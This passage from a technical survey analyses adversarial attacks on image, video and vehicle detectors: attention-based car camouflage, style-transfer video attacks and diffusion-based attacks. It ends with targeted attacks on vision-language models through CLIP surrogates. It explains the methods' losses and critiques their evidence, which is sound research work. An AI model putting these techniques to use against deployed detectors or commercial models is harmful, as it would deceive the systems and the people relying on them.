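| The original region and one separate pixel at 0.8 | 0.104 |
| The original region moved from the car to the road | 0.200 |

The last two rows show weaknesses in the loss. Because it is an average over regions, one extra bright pixel almost halves it, even though the map is as bright on the car as before. The formula also does not include the car's location, so moving the whole region onto the road leaves the loss unchanged, although the method is meant to draw attention away from the car.

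DAS has no term that rewards a wrong class, so the attack succeeds only if weakening the evidence for the correct class lets another class score highest. The AoA loss, by contrast, also strengthens the attention map of the runner-up class.

### Keeping the car's paint close to a picture

The "dual" in the name refers to the model's attention and to human attention. To avoid the latter, DAS starts from an ordinary picture, such as a smiling face, on the assumption that people find a painted car less suspicious than one covered in abstract noise. It then penalises changes to that picture:

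$$L_e = \left\lVert (\beta E+1)\odot(T_{adv}-T_0)\right\rVert_2^2.$$

Here $T_0$ is the car's texture with the original picture on it, $T_{adv}$ is the altered texture, and $E$ is 1 on the picture's edges and 0 elsewhere. Wang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 8, so the loss multiplies a change on an edge by 9 before squaring it. That change adds 81 times as much to the loss as the same change in a flat area, which helps preserve the outline of the face. The full objective is $L_d+\lambda(L_e+L_s)$, where $L_s$ is a smoothness loss like AdvCam's.

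$L_e$ compares textures position by position, unlike the losses in style transfer based on Gram matrices. DAS therefore preserves one particular picture, and even shifting the face slightly would raise the loss.

*Stealthy Vehicle Adversarial Camouflage Texture Generation Based on Neural Style Transfer* (Cai, Di and colleagues, 2024) uses a Gram-matrix loss on a vehicle. Its camouflage covers the entire body, whereas DAS covers only part of it. Its objective uses the detector's boxes, class scores and confidence, but no attention map.

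### DAS in a simulator and on a toy car

The main DAS experiments used CARLA, a driving simulator, with 12,500 images for training and 3,000 for testing. DAS lowered the accuracy of ResNet-152, a classifier the attack had not used, from 73.5% to 32.5%. This 41-point drop was unusually large. In Wang and colleagues' later comparison, DAS lowered accuracy by an average of 22.7 points across the six convolutional classifiers.

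The effect on detectors was much weaker after printing. In photographs of a toy car with the printed pattern, YOLOv5's detection score fell only from 100% to 92.4%. Xie, Ruan and colleagues ran a similar test with a toy truck and newer detectors in *Unnoticed Yet Effective* (2026). DAS lowered average precision (1 for a perfect detector) from 0.739 to 0.715 for YOLOv8 and from 0.922 to 0.619 for GroundingDINO, which finds objects from text descriptions. In their simulator, the drop for YOLOv8 was much larger, from 0.556 to 0.325. A good result in simulation is therefore weak evidence that a printed camouflage will fool the same detector.

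### Whether people find DAS natural

The 2021 work tested naturalness with 106 people, and its researchers presented DAS as more natural than earlier attacks. In a larger study, *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (2023), Li, Zhang and colleagues asked 126 people to rate images of rendered cars from 1 to 5. Clean cars averaged 3.93, while MeshAdv, the most natural of the five attacks, averaged 2.77. DAS and AdvCam both scored lower. Three of these researchers also worked on the 2024 extension of DAS, so they had no obvious reason to understate its naturalness.

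Replacing the smiling face with a cat, the most natural picture tested, raised DAS's score by about 5%. That is at most 0.14 points, and the gap to a clean car was more than 1.1 points, so choosing a better picture cannot close much of the gap.

Li and colleagues also recorded where participants looked. People rated an attack as less natural when their gaze settled more on the vehicle, which supports the idea behind DAS. But gaze patterns for DAS did not differ measurably from those for the other attacks, so there is no sign that DAS diverted people's attention.

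Making the camouflage look more natural also weakens the attack. In their extended version, Wang and colleagues tried ten values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. As $\lambda$ rose, the classifiers' accuracy first recovered and then levelled off. They had found the same trade-off with DAS.

### Adding evidence for a wrong class

The 2024 extension, called the Transferable Attention Attack (TA2), adds the wrong-class term that DAS lacks. It takes the class $c$ that the classifier gives to the seed picture on its own, and computes an attention map $S^c$ for that class. With a mask $m$ that is 1 on the painted area and 0 elsewhere, the new term is

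$$L_l=\log\sum(1-m)\odot S^c-\log\sum m\odot S^c.$$

If the map for the wrong class totals 2 on the painted area and 8 elsewhere, the loss is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. If the totals are swapped, the loss is about −1.39. The new term therefore depends on both the class chosen and where its map is concentrated.

The new term, which builds up attention for a wrong class, also works better than the original DAS attention loss, which breaks up attention for the correct one. The new term alone lowered accuracy by an average of 25.7 points, compared with 22.7 for the DAS loss alone. Combining them added little, lowering accuracy by 27.2 points. In a study of 165 people, however, TA2 looked less natural than DAS.

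TA2 transfers best to convolutional networks, with an average attack success rate of 47.6%. The rate falls to 29.5% on vision transformers and 17.1% on vision-language models, which fits the earlier evidence that attention differs between model families. A targeted version, which tries to produce a chosen label, succeeded on only 0.09% to 15.1% of images, depending on the classifier.

### Matching the car to its surroundings

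Xie and colleagues' method, UYE, replaces the seed picture with a pattern fitted to the scene. It first optimises the car's texture so that the rendered car matches the colours of many background images. It then alters this pattern to reduce attention on the car, while penalising changes that move it too far from the first pattern or make it look unnatural.

UYE computes its attention map with DINOv2, a general-purpose vision encoder, and a small extra layer that Xie and colleagues trained on the outlines of objects in COCO photographs. The map therefore has no class, and it predicts where the foreground objects are rather than showing what a particular detector relied on. One term of the attack reduces the map's overlap with the car. Another is

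$$L_{attn}=A_f-0.1A_b,$$

where $A_f$ and $A_b$ are the map's average values on the car and on the background. Unlike the DAS loss, this one responds to location. Suppose a car fills 20 of 100 pixels, and the map is 0.8 on the car and 0.1 elsewhere. Moving the bright region to 20 pixels of road lowers $L_{attn}$ from 0.79 to 0.07, while the DAS loss stays at 0.2.

For the naturalness penalty, Xie and colleagues collected 5,000 scores from the vision-language model GPT-4o and trained a network to predict them. With carefully designed prompts, GPT-4o's average scores correlated at 0.93 with those of 20 volunteers, but this comparison covered only seven kinds of camouflage.

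The table shows average precision in the simulator, where lower values mean a stronger attack. The last column shows volunteers' naturalness ratings, with higher scores for more natural cars.

| Car surface | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | Co-DETR | GroundingDINO | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.479 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.606 | not tested |
| Scene colours, no attack | 0.247 | 0.452 | 0.540 | 0.341 | not tested |
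| DAS | 0.120 | 0.325 | 0.310 | 0.146 | 2.55 |
| UYE | 0.137 | 0.218 | 0.277 | 0.120 | 6.02 |

The second row is a control that separates ordinary camouflage from the attack on attention. Matching the scene's colours accounts for about two thirds of UYE's effect on Faster R-CNN and more than half on GroundingDINO, but less than a third on YOLOv8 and a fifth on Co-DETR.

DAS may have received a low human rating partly because Xie and colleagues covered every visible surface of the car with each pattern, although DAS was meant for only part of it. UYE's human rating is more convincing than its GPT-4o scores, because its training rewarded patterns that GPT-4o would be likely to prefer.

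UYE also trades some attack strength for a more natural appearance. Without the two penalties, it lowered YOLOv8's precision to 0.124 instead of 0.218, but its GPT-4o naturalness score dropped from 5.86 to 3.78.

Compared with the plain toy truck, UYE's camouflage lowered GroundingDINO's precision from 0.922 to 0.802 but raised YOLOv8's from 0.739 to 0.838. The scene-coloured pattern alone raised YOLOv8's precision further, to 0.898, so this base pattern may have made the truck easier to detect against asphalt.

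Other recent work develops the two ideas separately. *Transferable Adversarial Camouflage Attacks with Multi-layer Topology Tuning for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) extends the connected regions of DAS to attention maps from several layers and uses losses for smoothness and printable colours. It reports success rates of 56.3% on Faster R-CNN and 93.4% on Deformable DETR. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* focuses on appearance and can base its patterns on visual concepts in the scene.

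### StyleFool and whole video frames

*LocalStyleFool* builds on *StyleFool* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), an attack that restyles every pixel of a video to fool classifiers that name the action in a short clip, such as archery or golf. The attacker sees only the model's top label and its confidence score, and tries to use as few queries as possible.

StyleFool first picks a style image whose colours are close to those of the video. It reduces the video's first frame and each candidate image to three main colours, then adds up the distances for every pairing of a video colour with a candidate colour. Choosing the lowest total can favour a worse match. If a video's colours lie at 0, 5 and 10 on a single scale, a candidate with the same three colours has a total of 40, while one with three colours at 5 has a lower total of 30 and is preferred. For targeted attacks, the choice also depends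 on how confidently the model assigns the candidate to the target class.

The attack then restyles the video with content, style and smoothness losses. A fourth loss uses the estimated motion between frames to keep the new texture from flickering. If the restyled video does not fool the model, the attacker queries the model to guide further small changes.

The attacker uses these queries to estimate the gradient. They add a random noise pattern to one copy of the video, subtract it from another, and query the model on both. If confidence in the target class is 0.62 for the first and 0.58 for the second, adding the pattern helps. Averaging many patterns, each weighted by its difference in confidence, gives an estimated gradient for PGD. A targeted attack starts from a video that already has the target label and moves it towards the restyled video without losing that label.

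About half of StyleFool's untargeted attacks needed no further changes after restyling. On one classifier, StyleFool averaged 2,013 queries per untargeted attack, compared with 37,897 for H-Opt, which limits faint changes to salient regions of selected frames. H-Opt also uses many queries to find its first direction, so the difference does not show that limiting the region is harmful.

### Choosing regions in LocalStyleFool

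Restyling whole frames can produce obvious mistakes, such as green skin, so *LocalStyleFool* restyles only selected regions. It runs the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose segmentation network, on the first frame at its original resolution, then shrinks the video to the classifier's input size.

To rank the resulting segments, the attack computes a Grad-CAM map with ResNet-50, an image classifier that serves as the surrogate. The map describes a still frame, so it cannot show what the video model learns from motion. For each segment, the attack adds up the Grad-CAM values and counts the pixels. It rescales both quantities to run from 0 to 1 across the segments and combines them:

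$$L_{total}=(1-\alpha)L_{grad}+\alpha L_{area}.$$

The following invented example uses a frame from a football match, with $\alpha$ set to 0.5.

| Segment | Total Grad-CAM value | Pixels | Rescaled Grad-CAM | Rescaled area | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player | 50 | 600 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Ball | 10 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pitch | 30 | 2,100 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

The pitch ranks first and the ball last, although the pitch has the lowest average Grad-CAM value per pixel of the three and the ball has the highest. The ranking counts size twice, because a larger segment also has a larger Grad-CAM total. The attack selects segments in ranked order until their combined area exceeds a set share of the frame.

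The styles come from another video, which belongs to the target class in a targeted attack. The attack segments that video's first frame and ranks its regions in the same way, then pairs regions by rank, so the highest-ranked region of the original takes its style from the highest-ranked region of the other video. This pairing doesn't ensure that the regions show similar content, so grass may take its texture from something other than grass.

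The style loss for each pair uses masked Gram matrices, and the method shrinks the masks to fit each layer despite the boundary problems described earlier. A realism loss discourages distortions that would not occur in a photograph. A tracking model follows the original regions through the later frames, and each region keeps the same style.

The last step uses queries to fine-tune the video, as in StyleFool. In the published algorithm, this step does not take the region masks as input, so its small changes can fall outside the regions where the large style changes were made.

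### Query counts and user ratings

Both methods fooled the classifiers on all 150 randomly chosen videos. The table gives the average number of queries per attack on three video datasets.

| Dataset and classifier | StyleFool, targeted | LocalStyleFool, targeted | StyleFool, untargeted | LocalStyleFool, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCF-101, C3D | 73,104 | 70,425 | 3,676 | 3,575 |
| UCF-101, I3D | 32,074 | 33,472 | 6,557 | 7,052 |
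| HMDB-51, C3D | 38,804 | 41,833 | 2,032 | 2,438 |
| HMDB-51, I3D | 24,078 | 23,174 | 2,290 | 1,614 |
| Kinetics-700, R3D | 19,204 | 17,098 | 724 | 598 |
| Kinetics-700, I3D | 24,573 | 25,307 | 1,536 | 1,298 |

LocalStyleFool needed fewer queries in seven of the twelve comparisons and more in the other five, with differences ranging from 30% fewer to 20% more. Restyling alone fooled the classifier in 53% of its untargeted attacks but only about 8% of its targeted ones. Much of the untargeted success therefore comes from the classifiers' sensitivity to unusual textures, as in the whole-image attacks described earlier.

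An ablation on 50 videos suggests the attention map helps modestly. Ranking regions by area alone required over 12% more queries on average, because the chosen regions sometimes missed the main content. Ranking by Grad-CAM alone could select regions too small for the attack to work well.

The claimed advantage is in appearance. In a questionnaire, participants rated naturalness and consistency (smooth transitions within and between frames) from 1 to 5. The researchers excluded three people who finished too quickly, leaving 97 responses. The comparison included STDE, which pastes patches from other videos into the clip.

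| Videos | Naturalness | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| STDE | 2.32 | 1.91 |
| StyleFool | 3.06 | 3.24 |
| LocalStyleFool | 3.45 | 3.65 |
| Unaltered | 3.60 | 3.92 |

LocalStyleFool closed about 70% of the gap in naturalness between StyleFool and unaltered videos. When participants compared the two attacks, 40.2% thought only LocalStyleFool's video was real and 20.6% thought only StyleFool's was. When they compared LocalStyleFool's videos with unaltered ones, 34.0% thought only LocalStyleFool's was real and 37.1% thought only the original was, so they could barely tell the two apart.

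The comparison with StyleFool does not show how much of this improvement comes from restyling selected regions. LocalStyleFool also adds the realism loss, works at the original resolution and chooses its styles differently. A fairer test would compare it with a version of StyleFool that uses the same realism loss, resolution and source of styles.

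## Placing the change with diffusion models

The style attacks described so far need extra losses to keep a large change from looking artificial. A diffusion model can do much of this work because it has learned what ordinary images look like. Training adds random noise $\varepsilon$ to a clean image $x_0$, in the proportions

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

and teaches a network to predict the noise. The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls as the step $t$ grows. When it is 0.81, for example, the result is 0.9 times the image plus 0.44 times the noise. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, usually guided by a text prompt. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model of this kind, does not work on pixels directly. An encoder first compresses the image into a smaller array of numbers, called a latent, and a decoder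 turns the denoised latent back into an image.

### Altering the latent instead of the pixels

To attack an existing photograph, the attacker first needs a latent that reproduces it. DDIM inversion finds one by running a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards for several steps. The attacker then changes this latent slightly, denoises and decodes it with the model, and gives the resulting image to a surrogate classifier. The attacker uses the gradient of the classifier's loss to update the latent, then repeats the cycle.

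A pixel budget is no longer a good measure of how visible such a change is. Suppose a row of pixels runs from bright sky to dark roof, with values 200, 200, 50, 50. If the altered latent moves the edge by one pixel, the row becomes 200, 200, 200, 50. One pixel has changed by 150 brightness steps, far more than the usual limit of 16, but few people would notice. Faint noise across the clear sky would stay within the limit but could be easier to see.

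Researchers often report the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the feature statistics of a set of images with those of ordinary photographs. Lower values mean the set looks more natural. However, FID does not compare each altered image with its original, so an attack that replaced every dog with a different, realistic dog could still score well.

### Spreading attention while keeping the layout

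Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack*, introduced DiffAttack, which *A Unified Framework for Stealthy Adversarial Generation via Latent Optimization and Transferability* (2025) credits as the first adversarial attack to use diffusion models. It inverts the last five of 20 denoising steps and then optimises the latent for 30 iterations, minimising

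$$L = 10\,L_{attack}+10{,}000\,L_{transfer}+100\,L_{structure}.$$

The first term is the negative of the classifier's loss on the correct label, so minimising it pushes the classifier towards a mistake. The other two terms use attention inside the diffusion model.

The transfer term uses cross-modal attention. The attacker prompts the diffusion model with the name of the correct class, such as "teapot", and averages the attention weights between that text and each image position over all the denoising steps. The resulting map is usually bright on the teapot. $L_{transfer}$ is the variance of this map, so the attack tries to make the map even.

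Suppose the map has four positions with the values (0.8, 0, 0, 0), which have a variance of 0.12. Spreading the same total evenly gives (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) and a variance of zero. Moving the 0.8 to the last position leaves the variance at 0.12, while lowering it to 0.4 without moving it reduces the variance to 0.03. The term therefore rewards dispersing or weakening attention, but not moving it to a chosen place.

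Chen and colleagues expected the attention term to improve transfer because a diffusion model trained on huge numbers of captioned images can also recognise objects. In effect, the diffusion model serves as a second surrogate. Results were similar when they replaced the term with an ordinary attack on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With VGG-19 as the main surrogate, other networks' accuracy under attack averaged 37.3% with CLIP and 38.2% with the attention term.

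The structure term uses the diffusion model's self-attention weights, which reveal the layout of a picture while depending less on its exact colours. The attack keeps an unaltered copy of the latent and penalises the squared difference between the two sets of self-attention maps:

$$L_{structure}=\lVert S_t-S_{t(fix)}\rVert_2^2.$$

The ablations suggest that the cross-modal term makes only a small difference. The table shows the average accuracy of ten other networks when Inception-v3 was the surrogate. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack. Accuracy on the unaltered images was about 89%.

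| Version of the attack | Average accuracy of other networks |
|---|---|
| Pixel changes of at most 16 steps, no diffusion model | 74.5% |
| Latent changes, no class name in the prompt | 70.0% |
| Latent changes, class name in the prompt | 66.5% |
| The same, with the cross-modal attention term | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement comes from using the diffusion model and naming the object in the prompt. The attention term adds 1.1 points.

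Measures that preserve structure have a larger effect, but they weaken the attack. Inverting five steps instead of ten lowered FID from 97.9 to 66.7. The self-attention term and a more accurate initial reconstruction lowered it further to 62.3, close to the 57.8 of unaltered images. In a separate test with VGG-19 as the surrogate, removing the structure controls reduced other networks' accuracy from 38.2% to 25.5%, but raised FID from 63.9 to 96.2.

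Chen and colleagues also tried to confine the change to the object. They turned the cross-modal attention map into a mask and used it to paste the altered pixels onto the original image at every iteration, so the classifier's loss was always computed on the masked image. FID improved to about 59, but the attack transferred less well to other networks, whose accuracy rose from 65.4% to between 73.3% and 76.5%, depending on the mask. The soft mask transferred worst. They suggested that the attack weakened because classifiers also use the background. Because the comparison changes only the mask, it gives more direct evidence of how masking affects transfer than most studies of masked PGD do.

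DiffAttack usually transferred better than attacks on pixels and had a lower FID. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it reduced other networks' average accuracy to 39.2%, against 40.9% for the best pixel attack, with an FID of 62.6 against 79.8. With Inception-v3, however, two older pixel attacks transferred better. DiffAttack also took about 30 seconds and 14 gigabytes of memory per image, while a basic pixel attack took 0.2 seconds and 0.3 gigabytes. *SCOOTER* (2025) includes DiffAttack in a study of how people rate adversarial images.

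DiffAttack was much weaker at producing a chosen label on unseen models. In a version without the transfer term, its targeted success rate was 61.4% on the VGG-19 surrogate and 0.1% on other networks. Larger optimisation steps raised these rates to 99.8% and 3.7%, but FID rose to 147.2.

### Carrying over content from a reference image

DiffAttack starts from an existing image, whereas Huang and Tang (2025), in *ScoreAdv*, generate a new one and can use a reference image to decide what it contains. The diffusion model generates an image of one class, such as a dog, while the attack steers the classifier towards another. After each denoising step has produced an image $\bar x_{t-1}$, the attack moves it slightly towards the wrong class $y_{tar}$:

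$$\tilde x_{t-1}=\bar x_{t-1}+\sigma_t^2 s_a\nabla\log p_f(y_{tar}\mid\bar x_{t-1}).$$

Here $p_f$ is the classifier's probability for that class, $s_a$ sets the strength of the attack, and $\sigma_t$ scales the change according to the noise level.

If there is a reference image, the method computes a saliency map $m$ for its correct class with ScoreCAM. Unlike Grad-CAM, ScoreCAM uses no gradients. It multiplies the image by one feature map at a time, runs the classifier on each result, and gives more weight to the feature maps that produce a higher score for the class. The attack then adds a matching amount of noise to the reference image and blends it in:

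$$x_{t-1}=(1-m)\odot\tilde x_{t-1}+m\odot x^{ref}_{t-1}.$$

A bright area of the map marks where masked PGD may change the image, whereas in ScoreAdv it marks where the reference image replaces most of the attack's changes so far. Because ScoreAdv blends repeatedly, even a moderate value protects a pixel. Where $m$ is 0.5, each blend halves the attack's earlier changes, so after ten blends only about 0.1% of a change would remain if denoising didn't alter it. Changes made in the last few steps survive better.

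The attack must therefore succeed while largely preserving the features that most strongly support the correct class. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ScoreAdv succeeded in 97.6% of attacks on that model and an average of 51.2% on nine others. DiffAttack's rates were 87.0% and 45.6%. AdvDiff, another attack that steers the denoising process but uses no reference image, reached 92.1% and 49.7%. ScoreAdv also optimises the starting noise between attempts, so these rates do not isolate the saliency map's contribution.

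### Adding an object to carry the change

In *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack*, Jiang, McDonagh and colleagues (2026) protect the main object by adding a second, less prominent object to the background, which they call a carrier, so that much of the attack's change falls there. The main object should stay recognisable while the classifier assigns the image to a chosen wrong class.

Their tests used 20 particular subjects, including a certain cat, backpack and teapot, and 30 target classes. For each subject, they trained a small add-on to the image generator FLUX from four or five photographs, then used it to generate a source image. A segmentation model outlined the subject in that image. They built and attacked the scene in three ways.

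Composite Reconstruction Attack (CRA) generates a background containing the carrier and pastes the subject onto it. It then inverts the last 15 of FLUX's 50 denoising steps and runs them forwards again with guidance towards the target class. The pasted subject can hide the carrier. In one example, a cat covered most of a coffee mug.

Clean Inpainting Reconstruction Attack (CIRA) uses FLUX to redraw the background around the subject (inpainting). It then attacks the finished clean picture in the same way as CRA.

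Joint Inpainting Attack (JIA) redraws the background and attacks it in one process, applying guidance during the last 15 steps. After each step, it restores the subject's area from the source image. The other two attacks use masks only to build the scene, so their guidance can also change the subject.

The experiments also used three kinds of carrier for each target class. A non-target carrier belongs to a different class with a similar shape, such as a minivan when the target is "ambulance" or a brown horse when it is "zebra". A hybrid carrier still belongs to that different class but has some features of the target, such as the yellow paint of a school bus. A target carrier belongs to the target class itself, so the picture for "ambulance" contains an ambulance.

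Jiang and colleagues explain the protection through the way the attack scales its gradient. It divides the whole gradient by its overall size, so the update has the same total strength whatever the picture contains. If $g_S$, $g_C$ and $g_R$ are the gradients on the subject, the carrier and everything else, the subject's share of the update is

$$\frac{\lVert g_S\rVert}{\sqrt{\lVert g_S\rVert^2+\lVert g_C\rVert^2+\lVert g_R\rVert^2}}.$$

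If the gradient sizes are 3 for the subject and 4 for the rest, the subject's share without a carrier is 3/5, or 0.6. Adding a carrier with a gradient of 12 reduces it to 3/13, or 0.23. These figures depend on the other gradients staying the same when the carrier is added, which may not happen because the two pictures differ. An attacker could also reduce the change to the subject by turning down the guidance, so the carrier should be judged by whether it protects the subject when the attacks are equally successful.

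The table gives the main results for 600 pairs of subject and target. The first success rate is the share of attacks that made ResNet-50 rank the target first. The second is looser. It is the share that put the target among the top five answers of a model the attack had not used, averaged over five such models. Subject similarity compares features of the subject before and after the attack, where 1 means no difference.

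| Attack | Carrier | ResNet-50, top answer | Other models, top five | Subject similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carrier | None | 93.3% | 2.2% | 0.953 |
| CRA | Non-target | 96.5% | 7.2% | 0.986 |
| CRA | Hybrid | 98.3% | 15.2% | 0.982 |
| CRA | Target | 98.0% | 34.2% | 0.985 |
| CIRA | Non-target | 95.0% | 3.0% | 0.980 |
| CIRA | Hybrid | 95.0% | 3.1% | 0.981 |
| CIRA | Target | 99.7% | 52.1% | 0.981 |
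| JIA | Non-target | 29.7% | 5.1% | 0.996 |
| JIA | Hybrid | 27.8% | 5.3% | 0.996 |
| JIA | Target | 74.2% | 55.1% | 0.996 |

JIA preserves the subject best but succeeds least often on ResNet-50. It is the closest of these methods to a masked attack, so its lower success rate fits the earlier argument that a mask removes options, although JIA also scales the guidance differently from the others. Hybrid carriers helped only CRA, because FLUX often failed to draw the target's features when it had to work around an existing subject.

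The high transfer rates come from target carriers, where the answer "ambulance" describes something in the picture. Before any attack, the five other models listed the target among their top answers for about 36% of these images. Excluding the images where they did lowers the transfer rates, averaged over target and non-target carriers, from 20.7% to 16.7% for CRA, from 27.6% to 23.2% for CIRA and from 30.1% to 26.2% for JIA. The attack therefore does more than exploit objects the models had already recognised. But when the target is absent, the gain over an attack with no carrier is small, except for CRA with hybrid carriers.

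The evidence that carriers protect the subject is stronger. With guidance ten times as strong, the attack succeeded every time on ResNet-50 without a carrier, with CRA and with CIRA. Subject similarity was 0.793 without a carrier, 0.935 with CRA and 0.981 with CIRA. CIRA's figure is the same to four decimal places as at the weaker setting, which is surprising given the large increase in guidance, so CRA's result is safer to rely on. Both carriers belonged to the target class, which may make the attack easier as well as drawing it away from the subject.

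An adapted version of NatADiff, which mixes features of the target into generated images without setting aside a place for them, can lose the image's subject. At its stronger setting, the attack succeeded 98.8% of the time, but the segmentation model found the subject in both the clean and attacked images in only 51% of pairs. The attack did not cause all of these failures, because some of the clean images already lacked a recognisable subject.

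To test whether the classifier relied on the carrier, Jiang and colleagues painted it white in images attacked with CRA. This stopped 597 of the 1,130 successful attacks (52.8%) from producing the target as the top answer. In the rest, the remaining parts of the image were enough to produce it. Whitening an equally large patch of background would help separate the carrier's role from the general effect of damaging an attacked image.

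In a human study, three people labelled each of the 5,400 attacked images by choosing its primary subject from four options. The majority picked the intended subject in all but two images. This shows that the carrier almost never became the primary subject, but participants did not judge whether the images looked altered or list what else they saw.

### Whether the result is still a perturbed image

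An image with an added ambulance differs from its source in a way that no pixel budget would allow. Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Attack*, offer an account under which it can still count as an adversarial example. They describe an attack as sampling from a product of two distributions:

$$p_{adv}(x)\propto p_{vic}(x\mid y_{tar})\,p_{dis}(x\mid x_{ori}).$$

The first factor is high for images that the classifier assigns to the target class, and the second is high for images close to the original, $x_{ori}$. If closeness is measured by squared $L_2$ distance, the second factor is a Gaussian centred on the original, so this description also covers ordinary perturbations.

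Zhang and colleagues then replace the single image with a concept, such as one particular corgi. They represent the concept with a diffusion model trained on pictures of that dog in many poses and places. A new picture of the same corgi on a beach is close to the concept, even though its pixels may differ greatly from those of every original photograph.

They prove that, under certain conditions, spreading out the second distribution brings it closer to the first. For a one-dimensional example, suppose the original image is at 0 and images that fool the classifier are around 3. A Gaussian centered on the original with a standard deviation of 1 has 1.1% of its peak height at 3, while one with a standard deviation of 3 has 61%. This is the reverse of the argument about masks, since allowing more images gives the attacker more options.

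In tests with 26 concepts and 30 target classes, the concept-based attack succeeded on 97.8% of attempts against ResNet-50, compared with 59.2% for the single-image version and 84.2% for DiffAttack. Both versions of Zhang and colleagues' attack could select the best of ten samples. When they selected the sample with the strongest target score, the concept-based images scored 0.881 for similarity in a user study and the single-image ones scored 0.804. The order was reversed for CLIP similarity, at 0.804 for the concept-based images and 0.858 for the single-image ones. This difference is to be expected, because a new pose or background can preserve the dog's identity while making the whole picture less similar.

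On this account, whether the whole edited image counts as an adversarial example depends on what the attacker has promised to preserve. If the attacker promised to preserve the original photograph, adding a carrier edits the scene, and the perturbation is the further change that makes the classifier fail. CRA and CIRA allow this distinction because both produce a clean image with the carrier before the attack starts. If the attacker promised to preserve only the subject, a new background is allowed, and the whole result can count as an adversarial example.

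Even if an edit preserves the concept, the classifier may not have made a mistake. Labeling a cat beside a minivan an "ambulance" is wrong whether the label must name the main subject or can name any object in the image. If a real ambulance is behind the cat, the label misses the main subject but correctly names another object. A fair test with target carriers would therefore ask a model about each object separately.

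### Repainting a vehicle to match the scene

An attacker can also edit only the surface of one object in a scene. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* does this with ControlNet, an add-on that lets a diffusion model follow inputs such as outlines and masks. The attack takes its style either from the pixels just around the vehicle or from something common in that kind of scene, such as sky for an aeroplane or water for a boat. The second option suits moving vehicles better because they would not need repainting for every location.

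Training has two stages. The first teaches ControlNet to restyle vehicles without attacking a detector, by minimising

$$L_i=L_{struct}+\alpha L_s+\beta L_b.$$

The structure loss $L_{struct}$ compares the lightness of the original and edited vehicle at each pixel, ignoring colour. A red door and a dark window can both turn green without increasing this loss if every pixel keeps its original lightness. The style loss $L_s$ compares average features of the vehicle with those of the reference area, so the two areas can differ in shape and layout. The background loss $L_b$ pushes the model to reconstruct the surroundings too, which helps it match the vehicle to them. The researchers use it only when the style comes from the vehicle's immediate surroundings.

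The second stage adds two losses:

$$L_a=L_i+\lambda L_{adv}+\gamma L_c.$$

The method computes $L_{adv}$ after pasting the edited vehicle onto the real background, and trains the model to make the detector classify the vehicle as background. The colour loss $L_c$ keeps the vehicle's colours close to those from the first stage. Without $L_c$, the attack tended to shift the colours while barely affecting the style loss.

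The researchers tested the method on aerial photographs of cars in New Zealand (LINZ) and on everyday photographs from COCO. The table gives average precision when the style came from the vehicle's surroundings. A detection counted as correct if its box overlapped the true box enough. Diff-PGD is an earlier style attack that uses a diffusion model.

| Images and detector | Unaltered | AdvCam | Diff-PGD | Image editing |
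|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINZ, Faster R-CNN | 98.3% | 90.5% | 73.2% | 18.3% |
| LINZ, ViTDet | 97.8% | 84.1% | 62.3% | 13.7% |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 85.6% | 64.7% | 61.1% | 15.0% |
| COCO, ViTDet | 91.4% | 70.5% | 68.5% | 19.2% |

Styles taken from a scene concept gave similar results, between 11.1% and 27.5%. The comparison favours the new method because AdvCam and Diff-PGD were designed for classifiers. DiffAttack, also built for classifiers, lowered Faster R-CNN's precision only from 98.3% to 98.0% on LINZ and from 85.6% to 77.7% on COCO. Ordinary camouflage probably also caused some of the drop with the new method, since matching a car to the scene's colours already made it harder to detect in Xie and colleagues' simulator.

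The edited vehicles also fooled models the attack had not used. Attacks computed with Faster R-CNN on COCO images lowered YOLOv8's average precision from 90.7% to 39.0%. When vision-language models were asked whether a vehicle was present, their accuracy fell from 87.5% to 31.8%. The effect across model types was larger than TA2, the extension of DAS, achieved with its painted cars, though the two studies used different images and measures.

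In a human study, participants chose which method's vehicle best matched the reference area. They chose the new method in 53.1% of cases when the style came from the surroundings and in 85.3% when it came from a scene concept. However, a vehicle that closely matches the reference area may still look unnatural, such as a boat with the texture of water on a lake.

For the physical test, the researchers 3D-printed models of scenes and cars, projected the edited images onto them instead of painting them, and photographed the result with a smartphone. Faster R-CNN's confidence clearly fell, while projecting unaltered images had little effect. The attack would be harder to carry out with a painted car because the method edits one view at a time and cannot separate a surface's colour from the light falling on it. Matching the surroundings also worked less well in photographs taken from the ground,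 where the pixels beside a car often belong to distant, unrelated objects.

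## Choosing regions and their order for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers in sentences, so an attacker can choose an entire caption as the goal. For example, the attacker may want the model to describe a photograph of a dog on a lawn as zebras at a zoo. The attacks in this section mostly pursue such goals with faint perturbations that change each pixel's brightness by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. An attack may eventually change the whole image, but each step works on only part of it, and the attacks differ mainly in how they choose that part.

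### Matching a caption through surrogate encoders

Against commercial models, the surrogates are usually several versions of CLIP. CLIP has an image encoder $f$ and a text encoder $g$, which turn their inputs into vectors. Its training brings the vectors of matching images and captions close together. To push an image $x$ towards a caption $y$, the attacker maximises the cosine similarity

$$\cos\left(f(x+\delta),\,g(y)\right)\qquad\text{with } |\delta_p|\le\epsilon \text{ at every pixel } p.$$

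Cosine similarity depends on the angle between two vectors and equals 1 when they point the same way. If the caption's vector is (0.6, 0.8) and the image's is (1, 0), the similarity is 0.6. A perturbation that turns the image's vector to (0.8, 0.6) raises the similarity to 0.96. The attacker hopes the target model's own image encoder will also place the perturbed image closer to the caption.

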